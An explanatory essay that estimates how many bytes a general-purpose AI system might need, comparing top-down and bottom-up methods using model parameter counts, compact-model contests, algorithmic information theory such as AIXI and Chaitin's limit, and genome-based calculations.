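# Top-down and bottom-up estimates of the size of a general-purpose AI system

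## What is being estimated, and the two ways of doing it

A general-purpose AI system can do most of the intellectual tasks a capable person can do, including tasks it wasn't specially trained for. Nobody knows how large such a system has to be. It might need a gigabyte of storage (a billion bytes, which any phone can hold), a terabyte (a thousand gigabytes, about the disk of a good laptop) or a thousand terabytes (which would take racks of disks in a data centre). The largest of these sizes is a million times the smallest, a difference of six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

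There are two ways to estimate the size of a general-purpose AI system. A bottom-up estimate starts from the smallest systems known to work and adds what they lack. A top-down estimate starts from the most capable current systems, subtracts what they do not need and adds what they still lack. The two estimates can be compared only if they have the same target, use the same unit and count the same parts, so those choices come first.

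### The meaning of "general-purpose"

Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and definitions of it vary enough to change the size estimate. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of test results, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. The scores date from October 2025 and do not cover later models.

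This definition's standard is a single person. Hendrycks and colleagues expressly exclude the pooled knowledge of all educated people, and they leave out physical skills and specialised economic know-how. A system can meet that standard without a good deal of what commercial models store.

Other standards would raise the estimate, in one case without limit. A 2024 definition by Morris and colleagues asks for human-level performance or better over a wide range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that no system with finite resources could meet this definition by direct performance alone. The paper also rejects human-centred definitions, because human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way", and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The complaint about the word "general" is fair, but it matters less for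 an estimate of size, which needs a fixed target more than a perfect one. Adaptation does affect size, though, because a system that learns fast can pick up a skill when it needs it, while one that cannot learn must store every skill beforehand.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, identifies a gap in the test-based family, to which the ten-ability score belongs. These definitions do not specify whether performing when prompted is enough. If an expert must write careful instructions before the system can do a task, part of the competence is the expert's and cannot be measured from the system's files.

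Lawmakers and advertisers use the term far more loosely. The French developer Mistral AI calls one of its models general-purpose in the data sheet *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of "general-purpose" models since 2 August 2025, according to *Mistral Large 4*, a news.at report on the company's newest release. A model can be general-purpose in both senses and still be unable to do much of what a capable person can.

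### Three measures of size

One possible measure is the length of the source code, the text that programmers write to define, train and run a system. When the website Edge asked its contributors for their "last question", the psychologist Christopher Chabris asked about something close to this. He wanted to know how complex the initial design would have to be for the simplest machine that could learn its way to a typical person's intelligence. However, a short design can produce a very large system. A programmer can give a neural network ten times as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, by changing one number in the code.

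The stored size of the trained system takes in those learned numbers:

stored size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, so working out a model's size in bytes requires knowing how many bits the developer uses to store each parameter. This also affects which hardware can run the model. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, and Mistral AI lists different hardware for its two versions. The 8-bit version runs on one server with Nvidia's H200 or B200 chips, while the 4-bit version runs on one server with the older H100s or A100s. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes in total, which is slightly too little for the 8-bit version and ample for the 4-bit version.

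The remaining measure is computation, the number of arithmetic operations a machine must carry out to produce each token, a word or fragment of a word. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so they need less computation than their stored size suggests. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters in total, most of them in 128 sub-networks called experts. According to news.at, the model uses four of these experts for each token, plus one that is always on, which makes about 52 billion active parameters. The total count determines how much storage the model needs, and the active count determines most of the computation. Since each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, Mistral Large 4 needs on the order of 100 billion operations per token. A conventional network of 52 billion parameters would need about as many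 operations but only a nineteenth of the storage. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes the same arrangement on a smaller scale, with 119 billion parameters in total and 6 billion active.

An estimate that combines one model's active parameter count with another's total count can thus be off by more than a factor of ten, even before it involves any claim about intelligence. The two counts also grow at different rates. From Mistral Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters, to Mistral Large 4, the total count rose by almost half and the active count by about a quarter.

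Of the three measures, stored size is the most direct answer to the question about gigabytes and terabytes. A related quantity, description length, is the number of bits in a program or file that fully specifies a system. For a trained system, this includes the code and the learned parameters. Neither figure means much without a limit on computing time, because a program can often save storage by recomputing what a larger program would look up. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect include such a limit, since speed is one of their ten abilities.

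### Enough, necessary, and first built

One working system of a given size is an existence proof that this size is enough. The most familiar example is the human brain. An existence proof sets an upper bound, but not a lower bound, on the minimum sufficient size, which is the smallest size at which some system could be general-purpose, whether or not anyone has built it. To show that a size is necessary, one would have to rule out every smaller system, and there are far too many to try. A one-gigabyte file, for example, has eight billion bits and so 2 to the power of eight billion possible contents. For the same reason, a hundred failed attempts at one gigabyte show only that those hundred designs did not work.

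A contest on a much narrower task gives an idea of how far the cap can lie above the minimum. EfficientQA, part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020, asked for programs that answer factual questions of the sort people type into Google. One track was for the smallest system to get at least 25% of the answers right. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, report that the smallest of the organisers' reference systems to reach 25% took up 5.65 gigabytes and scored 28%. The winning entry in November scored 26.78% with 29 megabytes, so anyone who took 5.65 gigabytes as a requirement when the contest opened in June would have overestimated the size needed by a factor of at least about 200.

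The 29-megabyte entry's size also doesn't show how narrow its abilities were or what was needed to build it. It compared each question with a stored list of questions and returned the answer to the nearest match, a method that suits short factual questions and little else. To build it, the team needed a larger language model to write the stored questions, about 40,000 for this version, and another question-answering system to remove the unreliable ones.

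General-purpose systems may well follow the same path, with a smaller system derived from a large first one. The size of the first system is therefore a separate quantity from the minimum size. It could be ten or ten thousand times as large, since the first builders will use whatever hardware and methods they have and will have little reason to make the system smaller until it works.

A real lower bound needs an argument about what a system must contain. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* gives one for the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 kibibytes of memory. A typical vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit without compression, and definitions would take still more room. The arithmetic is right, since the memory allows little more than three bytes per word. But compression weakens the argument, as does a floppy disk if disk storage counts. Even without these objections,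 the bound would be about four orders of magnitude below a gigabyte, so it would exclude none of the answers in dispute.

### Where the system ends

Whether to count a disk is part of a wider question about what to include in a system's size. *Designing a Minimal Retrieve-and-Read System for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Yang and Seo, 2021) starts with a program that finds relevant passages of Wikipedia and picks the answer out of them. Its neural networks took up about 1.2 gigabytes, the supporting software 1.4, the text of the passages 13, and the index for searching them 61. The paper gives the total as 77.5 gigabytes. Counting only the weights, as engineers call the learned parameters, would give less than one-sixtieth of that.

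Contest organisers have set different rules for what counts towards a system's size. Min and colleagues measured the size on disk of the complete software package, which avoided arguments over what was data, code or a parameter. The rule made the smallest entries harder to build, because they had no room for the standard deep-learning libraries and needed special compilation instead.

In 2026 OpenAI ran a contest to train the best language model within 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* explains that the limit covered the weights and the training code. A copy of the contest's questions and answers, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, defines the size as the compressed model plus the text of a single script, up to exactly 16,000,000 bytes. The rules banned downloads and network calls, and any data the model needed during the test also had to fit under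 the limit. The libraries that the script called did not count toward the limit, so a 16-megabyte entry would have measured considerably larger under EfficientQA's rules.

It is harder to decide whether working memory counts towards a system's size. A running model stores intermediate results for the text it is processing, which take up space in addition to the weights. These results can be large for a model such as the one described in Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, which accepts up to a million tokens at once. The distinction between weights and working memory was even less clear in one entry to OpenAI's contest. It kept training during the test, on passages that the organisers' program had already scored, and started afresh with each new document. OpenAI accepted the method after careful review, although the system that earned the score was, strictly speaking, no longer the file that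 the contestant had submitted.

A size estimate also depends on whether it includes tools, such as the web's storage when a model searches the web or a calculator's code when it calls one. One option is to leave them out, since people use tools too and nobody counts a library as part of a reader's brain. Another is to count everything the system needs to work offline. The second rule is stricter, easier to check, and better suited to a question about storage. Software libraries of about a gigabyte would add little to a terabyte system but would make up nearly all of the total for a 29-megabyte one.

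Either rule works as long as both estimates use the same one. If the bottom-up estimate counts only the weights of a small model that depends on a search index, and the top-down estimate counts everything on the server, part of the gap between them comes from counting different things.

### The two methods and their usual errors

In AI design, "top-down" commonly means that engineers lay out a system's structure in advance, and "bottom-up" means that the structure emerges from many simple parts, often through learning. In an estimate of size, the words indicate only whether the estimator starts from the whole system or from its parts. An estimator can therefore make a bottom-up estimate for a system that engineers planned in full detail.

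The bottom-up method takes a small working system and multiplies its size by a correction for missing abilities, which is the factor by which it would have to grow to become general-purpose. As an invented example, if a 1-gigabyte model seemed to need thirty times its size to cover everything it could not do, the estimate would be 30 gigabytes. This estimate tends to be too low because the estimator can correct only for gaps he knows about. Small systems usually get noticed for doing well on a test, but any test covers only a small part of what a person can do, and the correction leaves out abilities that nobody tested. For example, EfficientQA tested its 29-megabyte entry on answering questions, which doesn't reveal that the system can't produce a plan or a proof.

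The top-down method divides the size of a large system by a correction for removable size, the factor by which that system could shrink without losing generality. A terabyte with a correction of ten gives 100 gigabytes, again with invented figures. The result tends to be too high because the estimator can subtract only what somebody has learned how to remove, and because developers build for customers, who want more than one person's range. Mistral Large 4, for example, handles over 160 languages. Yang and Seo shrank their own program 160-fold, from 77.5 gigabytes to 485 megabytes. Discarding 94% of the Wikipedia passages removed about 70 gigabytes, and the rest of the reduction came from smaller networks and coarser numbers. Accuracy on the test questions fell from 36% to 32%. Before that work, an estimator would have had no good reason to assume a correction anywhere near 160.

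Both tendencies can reverse. A bottom-up estimate is too high when the small system it starts from uses its space inefficiently. OpenAI's contest allowed only ten minutes of training on eight chips, so better 16-megabyte models almost certainly exist. An estimator who assumes the contest's winners are the best possible models of that size will add too much. The estimate will also be too high if the estimator adds room for each missing ability separately when several could share the same machinery.

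A top-down estimate is too low when the best current systems lack an ability that takes a lot of space. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage suggests this could happen, because shrinking the model would not show how much space the missing ability needs. The estimate is also too low when a shrunken model keeps its test scores but loses abilities that the tests do not cover.

Some estimators who start from large models have therefore adjusted upward. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) suggests, with "significant uncertainty", that a system with 10 to 100 trillion parameters might reach or approach general intelligence. At 8 bits each, those parameters would take up 10 to 100 terabytes. One obstacle the paper lists is keeping track of a long context without making the model disproportionately large. How much that obstacle adds to the total depends partly on what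 counts as part of the system, since it might store its memories in its weights or in ordinary files on a disk.

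## What theory says about the shortest general-purpose program

A general-purpose system might need only a few kilobytes of code if it could run for as long as it needed. This reasoning comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures objects by the length of the programs that produce them. Its results about very short programs assume unlimited running time.

### Kolmogorov complexity

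The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length of q : U(q) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and q stands for the programs written for it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because one line of code prints it. Nearly every string of a million random bits has a complexity of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than there are such strings. High complexity is therefore not a sign of intelligence. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that random noise has the highest complexity of all, while small machines can generate whole universes.

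K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in the other machine's language. Switching languages therefore changes K by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the object. A 100-kilobyte interpreter is negligible next to a terabyte file, but it is a hundred times the size of a one-kilobyte program. Someone could even design a language in which a single bit stands for a complete general-purpose system, so the minimum in that language would be one bit.

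The same difficulty comes up with real software. *Surprises in Logic* (Baez, 2016) describes a program of less than 4 kilobytes that generates an animated film of an alien planet on a Windows XP machine. Baez's friend Bruce Smith, a programmer, remarked that a fair count would include some of the operating system, the graphics drivers and the hardware, though much less than one might think if somebody rewrote them purely for compactness. A claim that intelligence fits in a few hundred bytes therefore means little unless its author names the language and the machine.

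### AIXI and its computable relatives

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a general agent, a system that acts and learns from the results. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines it. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment.

To choose an action, AIXI considers every program that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's past actions. It treats each program as a hypothesis about the environment and gives it a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then calculates the expected reward of each possible course of action over a fixed number of future cycles and takes the first step of the best one. The complete rule fits on one line of mathematics and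 contains nothing specific to chess, language or driving. It assumes only that some program could generate the environment.

No computer can carry out this rule. It calls for a sum over infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will run forever without producing anything. Hutter therefore built a bounded version, AIXItl, which competes only against agents of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Before it starts, AIXItl goes through every string of a chosen length, l_P, and checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its own future reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and discards any longer than l. In each cycle it runs all the survivors for up to t steps and takes the action of whichever one gives the highest estimate. Hutter gives these costs:

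- length of AIXItl: of the order of log(l × t × l_P)
- set-up time: of the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P)
- time per cycle: of the order of 2^l × t

The length hardly grows because only the three numbers that set the limits change, while the rest of the code stays the same. A limit of one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, takes 33 bits to write down. People who have discussed the question online estimate the rest of the code at between a page and about 300 lines. The running time, however, includes a factor of 2^l, which is already about 10^301 when l is only 1,000 bits and has 2.4 billion digits when l is a gigabyte. The set-up takes even longer, since Hutter expects a proof about a program to be much longer than the program.

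The AIXItl program is short, but it can also need a huge amount of working memory. It continues each surviving program from where it stopped in the last cycle, so it must store the state of every one, and there could be up to about 2^l of them. If working memory counts toward size, AIXItl would be far larger than any system anyone has proposed to build. Hutter also acknowledges a gap in its guarantee. An agent might act well without being able to back its choices with provable estimates, and AIXItl need not match such an agent.

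In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) produced a version of AIXI that does run. They replaced the set of all possible programs with a mixture of prediction trees that use only recent history. Instead of searching the future in full, they sampled possible futures at random, concentrating on the promising ones. On a computer with eight processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, their agent learned, without being given the rules, to get through a four-cell maze, play a three-card version of poker, and play tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. It needed 500,000 cycles of experience and about four seconds of search per move to play tic-tac-toe close to perfectly.

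Veness and colleagues got AIXI to run by giving up most of its generality. In their experiments, the agent predicted from at most the last 96 bits of its history, the equivalent of twelve characters of text. A user who compiled the program reported a size of about 3 megabytes, nearly all of it mathematical libraries. Because the program is so limited, its size does not give an upper bound on the size of a general-purpose system.

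### A program that searches for the answer

Contributors to online forums have proposed a simpler way to set an upper bound on the minimum length. A short program would list all possible programs in order of length, test each on hard problems, and print the first to solve them. If the search ends with a general-purpose system, that system's Kolmogorov complexity cannot exceed the length of the searching program, because running the search produces it. Listing programs takes a few lines of code, and the search can handle candidates that never finish by running many in turns and giving each more time in later rounds. The test makes up nearly all of the searching program's length, and the proponents see no reason why a good test should need a megabyte.

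The argument puts an upper bound on the program's description length but not on its stored size. The file that the search outputs might take up a terabyte, even though its Kolmogorov complexity would be below a megabyte.

The main objection is that the test would produce false positives. Infinitely many programs give the right answers by chance, for instance because they contain a table that happens to match the questions. A search that tries the shortest programs first will stop at the first one that passes, which could easily be a narrow program. EfficientQA's 29-megabyte entry, which matched questions against a stored list, would be a false positive if that contest were treated as a test of general ability.

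Defenders reply that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A tester can multiply two large primes, ask for the factors of the product, and verify the answer with one multiplication. A few lines of code can generate more such problems than any table of reasonable size could hold. As the problems get harder, a table of answers has to grow quickly, while a program that works out the answers hardly has to grow at all. The reply requires a time limit for each candidate, because otherwise a program that tries every possible answer and checks each one would also pass.

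This rules out the tables but not the narrow solvers. If the test consists of factoring problems, the search will find a program that factors numbers. A test for a general-purpose system would have to cover most of what a capable person can do, and much of that, such as giving sound advice or judging a draft, has no short check. One suggestion is to ask for predictions about the world and wait to see whether they come true, but then part of the information comes from outside the searching program. A cap of one megabyte seems to me a plausible guess about how compactly somebody could write such a test, but it is unproven because nobody has written one.

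The search would also take too long to run. A machine that tested a billion billion programs every second for the age of the universe would only get through programs of up to about 118 bits, or 15 bytes.

### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

The arguments so far lower the estimated minimum size, but a 2006 theorem appears to raise it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that read an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

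For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every symbol. The first symbol is the opposite of the predictor's first guess. The predictor is then given that symbol and guesses the next one, which is again set to the opposite, and so on. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and a predictor that can learn all sequences with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself have a complexity of about a million bits. Legg also shows that a predictor of little more than n bits can learn all sequences with a complexity of up to n bits.

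The theorem is about learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity. It doesn't show that a machine able to predict the universe must be as complex as the universe, though some readers have concluded this. A single sequence can be far more complex than a program that learns it. For example, if a sequence is a million random bits followed by zeros forever, a program that always predicts zero makes about half a million mistakes and then no more.

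Another of Legg's results further limits what the theory implies for real systems. One predictor of fixed size can learn every sequence whose first n symbols take fewer than 2^n steps to generate, once n is large enough. At n = 300 this allows about 10^90 steps, more than any physical computer could carry out. Therefore, only sequences that nobody could compute in practice force a predictor to be large. The fixed-size predictor is also far too slow to use, because at each symbol it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps.

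Legg's theorem regains some relevance if both the predictor and the sequence must be fast. Reversing a guess takes almost no time, so any fast predictor fails on some sequence that can be generated about as quickly. An opponent with a copy of the predictor could produce this sequence by reversing each guess, but the weather would not. A person's guesses could be reversed in the same way, and a general-purpose system is defined as needing to do only what a capable person can. The theorem therefore sets no minimum size in bytes for such a system.

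### Why nobody can prove a large lower bound

*Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes how to approach K from above by running all programs shorter than the object for a set number of steps, noting the shortest one that produces it, and then repeating the search with more steps. The length of the shortest program found never increases as the search continues, but there is no way to tell when it has reached K.

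The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a deeper obstacle in the early 1970s, which he described in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974). For any consistent set of mathematical axioms, there is a number L such that no one can prove from the axioms that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than L, even though all but a finite number of strings do.

To see why, suppose the axioms could prove that some string has a complexity above L. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it found such a proof, then print the string it is about. The program has to contain a proof checker and the number L, but a number as large as a million takes only 20 bits to write down. If L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits, yet it prints a string that supposedly needs a program longer than L bits, which is a contradiction.

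L is small by the standards of modern software. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin (1995) showed that, for a version of the programming language LISP, axioms of N bits cannot prove that any specific object has a complexity above N + 4,696 bits. The constant changes with the language, and Baez quotes N + 2,359 bits for another version of LISP. For ordinary mathematics, Baez reports Smith's guess of a few kilobytes, and *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a rough ceiling of 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, for most natural choices. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that if the standard axioms of set theory had a complexity of 5,000 bits, they could not prove that any particular 6,000-bit string has a complexity above 5,000 bits, although the overwhelming majority of such strings do.

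People have long disagreed about what the theorem means. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), van Lambalgen, Fallis and Raatikainen have all criticised Chaitin's view that the complexity of a set of axioms measures its power. An estimate of the program's size doesn't depend on that view, because it requires only that the limit exists and that we know roughly how large it is.

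Chaitin's limit applies to proofs about particular objects, so it does not directly rule out a large lower bound on the size of every system in a class. Mathematicians can prove such bounds, and Legg's theorem is one. But suppose they proved that every general-purpose system has a complexity above a megabyte, and also that some specific file is a general-purpose system. Together the proofs would show that this file has a complexity above a megabyte, which Chaitin's theorem rules out for any ordinary axioms, so at most one of them is possible. Legg's work fits this pattern, since he also shows that beyond a certain n, which he puts on the order of 1,000, nobody can prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n.

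A limit on running time removes the logical obstacle, because one could in principle run every shorter program for the permitted time. In practice there are far too many programs to run, and each run would need a reliable test for general ability. The low end of any range therefore depends on judgement about which small designs are plausible.

### The argument from evolution

One argument for that judgement draws on the history of life. Over billions of years, evolution has probably produced all the interesting computations up to some low level of complexity. If a program of a few hundred bytes could improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people, evolution should have produced it by now, and we would see the results. So the smallest program that can do this must be larger than a few hundred bytes.

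The weak step is the assumption that evolution has tried everything small. There are about 10^241 different strings of 100 bytes. Even if evolution had made 10^50 independent trials, a deliberately generous figure, blind search would have covered only the programs of up to about 20 bytes. Evolution gets much further by building on partial successes, but only where each intermediate step is useful. Two-way radio would help many animals, but none has evolved it, perhaps because a transmitter and a receiver are each useless without the other. Evolution could have missed a short program in the same way if no similar programs were useful, and human programmers could miss it too.

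The choice of language is also a problem here, because a few hundred bytes of code need a machine to run them, and evolution had to produce the machine as well as the program. Other critics argue that evolution did find such a seed, since an early replicating cell led, after several billion years, to people who build computers. If so, the seed was extremely slow, and much of what it led to depended on its surroundings. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the related point that a whole planet's ecology may be implicit in a strand of self-replicating RNA in a tidal pool, but the ecology can do far more than the strand in the same amount of time.

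Some have also objected that if a runaway program had ever started, nobody would be here to discuss it. This objection is weaker than it seems, since people could still have lived before the program started. The argument gives some reason to doubt that there are programs of a few bytes that would run quickly in ordinary chemistry, but it cannot rule out a kilobyte of well-chosen code on a modern computer.

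### Length and running time

Hutter gives an example from cryptography of how much time a little storage can save. A short program can decrypt any message sent with the RSA method by first finding the two prime factors of the public key, but for keys of the usual length this would take impractically long. A program that has one of the factors stored can decrypt the message at once, and for a 2,048-bit key the factor takes up 128 bytes. Given the key, those bytes have almost no Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program could in principle compute them from it.

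No one knows how many such bytes intelligence needs. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a self-described exploratory essay, considers whether a single method could work efficiently across most real problems or whether efficient general ability consists of many specialised methods joined together. AIXI does not settle the matter, because its definition is short but its predictions combine an enormous number of separate programs. The essay relies on evidence that human perception is specialised. For example, damage to one part of the brain can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects. If intelligence is like this throughout, a fast system may have to store a great deal, unless it can build the specialised parts when it needs them.

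Code length without a time limit is therefore of little use to forecasters. Suppose someone proved that 5 kilobytes of code are enough for a general-purpose system with unlimited time. Companies could not use the proof to build a product, nor could governments use it to identify which computers were powerful enough to matter. Forecasters still would not know whether a system that answers as quickly as a person needs a megabyte or a terabyte.

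## The genome and the brain as working examples

People can do most intellectual tasks at the required speed, so a human being is a working example of a general-purpose system. One can estimate the size of both the human genome and the brain in bytes. The genome, a person's complete DNA, contains the inherited instructions from which a brain grows, and the adult brain is the result of that growth and years of learning. The genome comes to less than a gigabyte and the brain to as much as several thousand terabytes, so an estimate of a computer system's size depends greatly on which of the two the estimator treats as its counterpart.

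### The size of the genome

DNA is a chain of base pairs, each of which takes one of four forms, and picking one form out of four takes 2 bits. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, does the arithmetic for the 3 billion base pairs of the human genome:

3,000,000,000 × 2 ÷ 8 ÷ 1,024² ≈ 715 megabytes

The genome comes to 750 decimal megabytes. Franz notes that this is much smaller than Microsoft's Vista or Office. He concludes that the algorithm for general intelligence must be simple by the standards of modern software, and that researchers therefore face "a software problem, not a memory problem".

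The length of a genome is a poor guide to what the organism can do. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, lists the genome sizes of dozens of species. The lily has 37 times as much DNA as a human, and the pufferfish has about as many genes as a human with an eighth of the DNA. Human DNA is also highly repetitive. One short sequence, Alu, appears more than a million times and makes up about 11% of the total. Smith infers that about 98% of human DNA has no effect on the organism, which would leave around 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

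That percentage is open to dispute, because some DNA outside the genes controls when genes switch on, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of base pairs away. Biologists usually identify useful DNA by checking whether evolution has preserved its sequence, but this can miss some of it. One stretch differs almost completely between zebrafish and humans, yet the human version still works in zebrafish. If half the genome mattered, the figure would be about 360 megabytes instead of 12.5, but the most a person could inherit as DNA would still be 715 megabytes.

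### From megabytes to kilobytes

Several authors have reduced the figure further by counting only the part of the genome that concerns intelligence. The simplest such estimate is in Turchin's *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, which describes a human baby as an example of a minimal program that can improve itself. He puts the genome at 500 megabytes and the share responsible for the brain at 3%, which gives 15 megabytes, or less if junk DNA is excluded. He gives no source for either number.

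Franz quotes a longer calculation by Berglas from 2008. About 1.5% of DNA encodes genes, perhaps 10% of that has to do with intelligence, and humans and chimpanzees differ in about 1% of the gene-encoding regions:

715 megabytes × 10% × 1.5% × 1% ≈ 11 kilobytes

The 10% is Berglas's guess, introduced with the word "say". Franz allows that the result could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, but hardly more.

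Smith instead starts from the chemistry of development. Cells use DNA to make proteins, which interact with each other and with other chemicals to direct the growth of the body. Someone who knew how all these chemicals affect one another, and how much of each was present at the start, could in principle calculate the development of the whole person, including the brain. A description of this chemical network would therefore set an upper limit on the information needed, and Smith estimates that this description is much shorter than the DNA.

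His smaller model has 33,000 chemicals, made up of 23,000 proteins and 10,000 others. He assumes that two other chemicals directly affect each one, and he allows 48 bits per chemical for the strengths of its interactions and 5 bits for its starting concentration. Adding the bits that record which chemicals interact gives 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes. His larger model also counts the many variants of RNA, the molecule that carries copies of DNA instructions, and comes to 32.4 million bits, or about 4 megabytes. He then divides both by 50, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98% similar, and arrives at 6 and 81 kilobytes. (Both totals are slightly low. Smith seems to have worked out the wiring of the network with natural logarithms, where a count of bits needs logarithms to base 2. The correction adds about 13%, far less than the factor of four by which he says each result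 could be off.)

Dividing by 50, like the last step in Berglas's calculation, changes what the number measures. The result is the size of the *difference* between a human and an animal that can already see, move, remember and learn from experience. A software update of a few kilobytes is useless without the program it updates, and nobody has a program with a chimpanzee's abilities to start from.

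| Estimate | Deciding assumption | Result | Result without the comparison to chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin | 3% of the genome concerns the brain | 15 MB | 15 MB |
| Berglas, quoted by Franz | 10% of the genes concern intelligence, and 1% of that is specifically human | 11 KB | 1.1 MB |
| Smith, smaller network | only proteins and a few other chemicals matter, and 2% of the network is specifically human | 6 KB | 300 KB |
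| Smith, larger network | RNA variants matter too, and 2% of the network is specifically human | 81 KB | 4 MB |

Without that step, the estimates lie between 300 kilobytes and 15 megabytes. Even the difference between the species is less certain than these percentages make it look. Smith also estimates it directly from about 40 million known differences between the two genomes. If 2% of them matter and each takes 10 bits to describe, those that matter come to a megabyte. He halves this to keep only the changes in protein-coding stretches, then halves it again because only half of the changes happened on the human side. This leaves 250 kilobytes, about forty times his own lower estimate.

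The programmer John Carmack reached a similar size without using biology. In an interview quoted in *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022), he expected "tens of thousands of lines of code", few enough for one person to write. At 40 bytes a line, that would be roughly 0.4 to 4 megabytes. A commenter in the same discussion replied that a few lines of Python, a popular programming language, rely on decades of other people's work, and asked how many lines are in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Carmack's number therefore covers only the new code someone would have to write, and excludes the existing software it would rely on and everything the program would learn.

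### What the cell, the womb and upbringing add

To make a brain, DNA needs an egg cell with the machinery to read it, and then a womb. After birth, parts of the brain develop normally only if they receive outside input such as light. A child who never heard language would grow up unable to do most of the work that defines a general-purpose system. Critics of the genome argument say the brain could get much of its complexity from its surroundings, so a simple genome does not imply a simple brain.

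Defenders usually reply that these surroundings are necessary but carry little precise information. As a rough estimate for the cell, the starting concentrations of all the chemicals in Smith's model take 160,000 bits in the smaller version and 2.1 million in the larger, or 20 to 260 kilobytes. This leaves out how the parts of the cell are arranged in space, but the total would have to be a thousand times larger to rival the genome. The womb supplies warmth, oxygen, nutrients and hormones, which have to stay within certain ranges but do not specify how the brain is wired. The young visual system needs light, but almost any normally lit scene will do, so the details hardly matter and the light cannot convey many bits.

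Chemistry is a more serious objection to the argument than the womb is. A protein folds into its working shape under the laws of physics, without further instructions. In effect, those laws are the computer on which the genome runs, and a program on an ordinary computer would have to do without them. The laws may take little space to write down, but no existing machine could simulate an embryo atom by atom until it grew a brain. A practical program would have to replace the chemistry with something much faster, and nobody knows how many bytes that would take. The 715 megabytes are therefore a firm limit on inherited DNA but only a plausible limit on software that does the same job.

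Upbringing differs because it supplies an enormous amount of information. Smith estimates that a person's eyes take in 4 × 10^15 bits, or 500 terabytes, over 70 years, and that all the books in the world's libraries contain about 10^13 bits, a little over a terabyte. Culture carries a good deal of precise information, such as the contents of a chemistry textbook. But developers can give an AI system books and video too, as training data, so this material need not be part of the code that does the learning. Whatever the system retains from it still takes up space in the finished system.

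### Why the genome compares with learning code

The brain stores much of what it learns in its synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells influence each other. It has at least 10^14 of them. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) points out that the genome is far too small to set each one separately. The genome has about 6 billion bits, or one bit for every 17,000 synapses. People must therefore inherit mostly general rules about which types of cell grow where, roughly how they connect, and how experience changes the connections.

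In an AI system, the nearest counterpart of such rules is the code that defines and trains a neural network, while a trained model corresponds to the adult brain. Comparing 715 megabytes of DNA with a terabyte of learned parameters therefore doesn't show that the model is a thousand times too large, because the DNA contains instructions for learning and the parameters are the results of learning. A newborn has the full genome but can do no intellectual work, and needs about twenty years of input to meet the definition of a general-purpose system.

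The minimum length of the learning code depends on how many learning methods the brain uses. Franz takes some encouragement from an experiment on newborn ferrets, in which researchers routed signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The neurons there took on properties of visual neurons. If one part of the brain can take over another's job, the brain may use a single learning method for much of its work, and the code for one method can be short.

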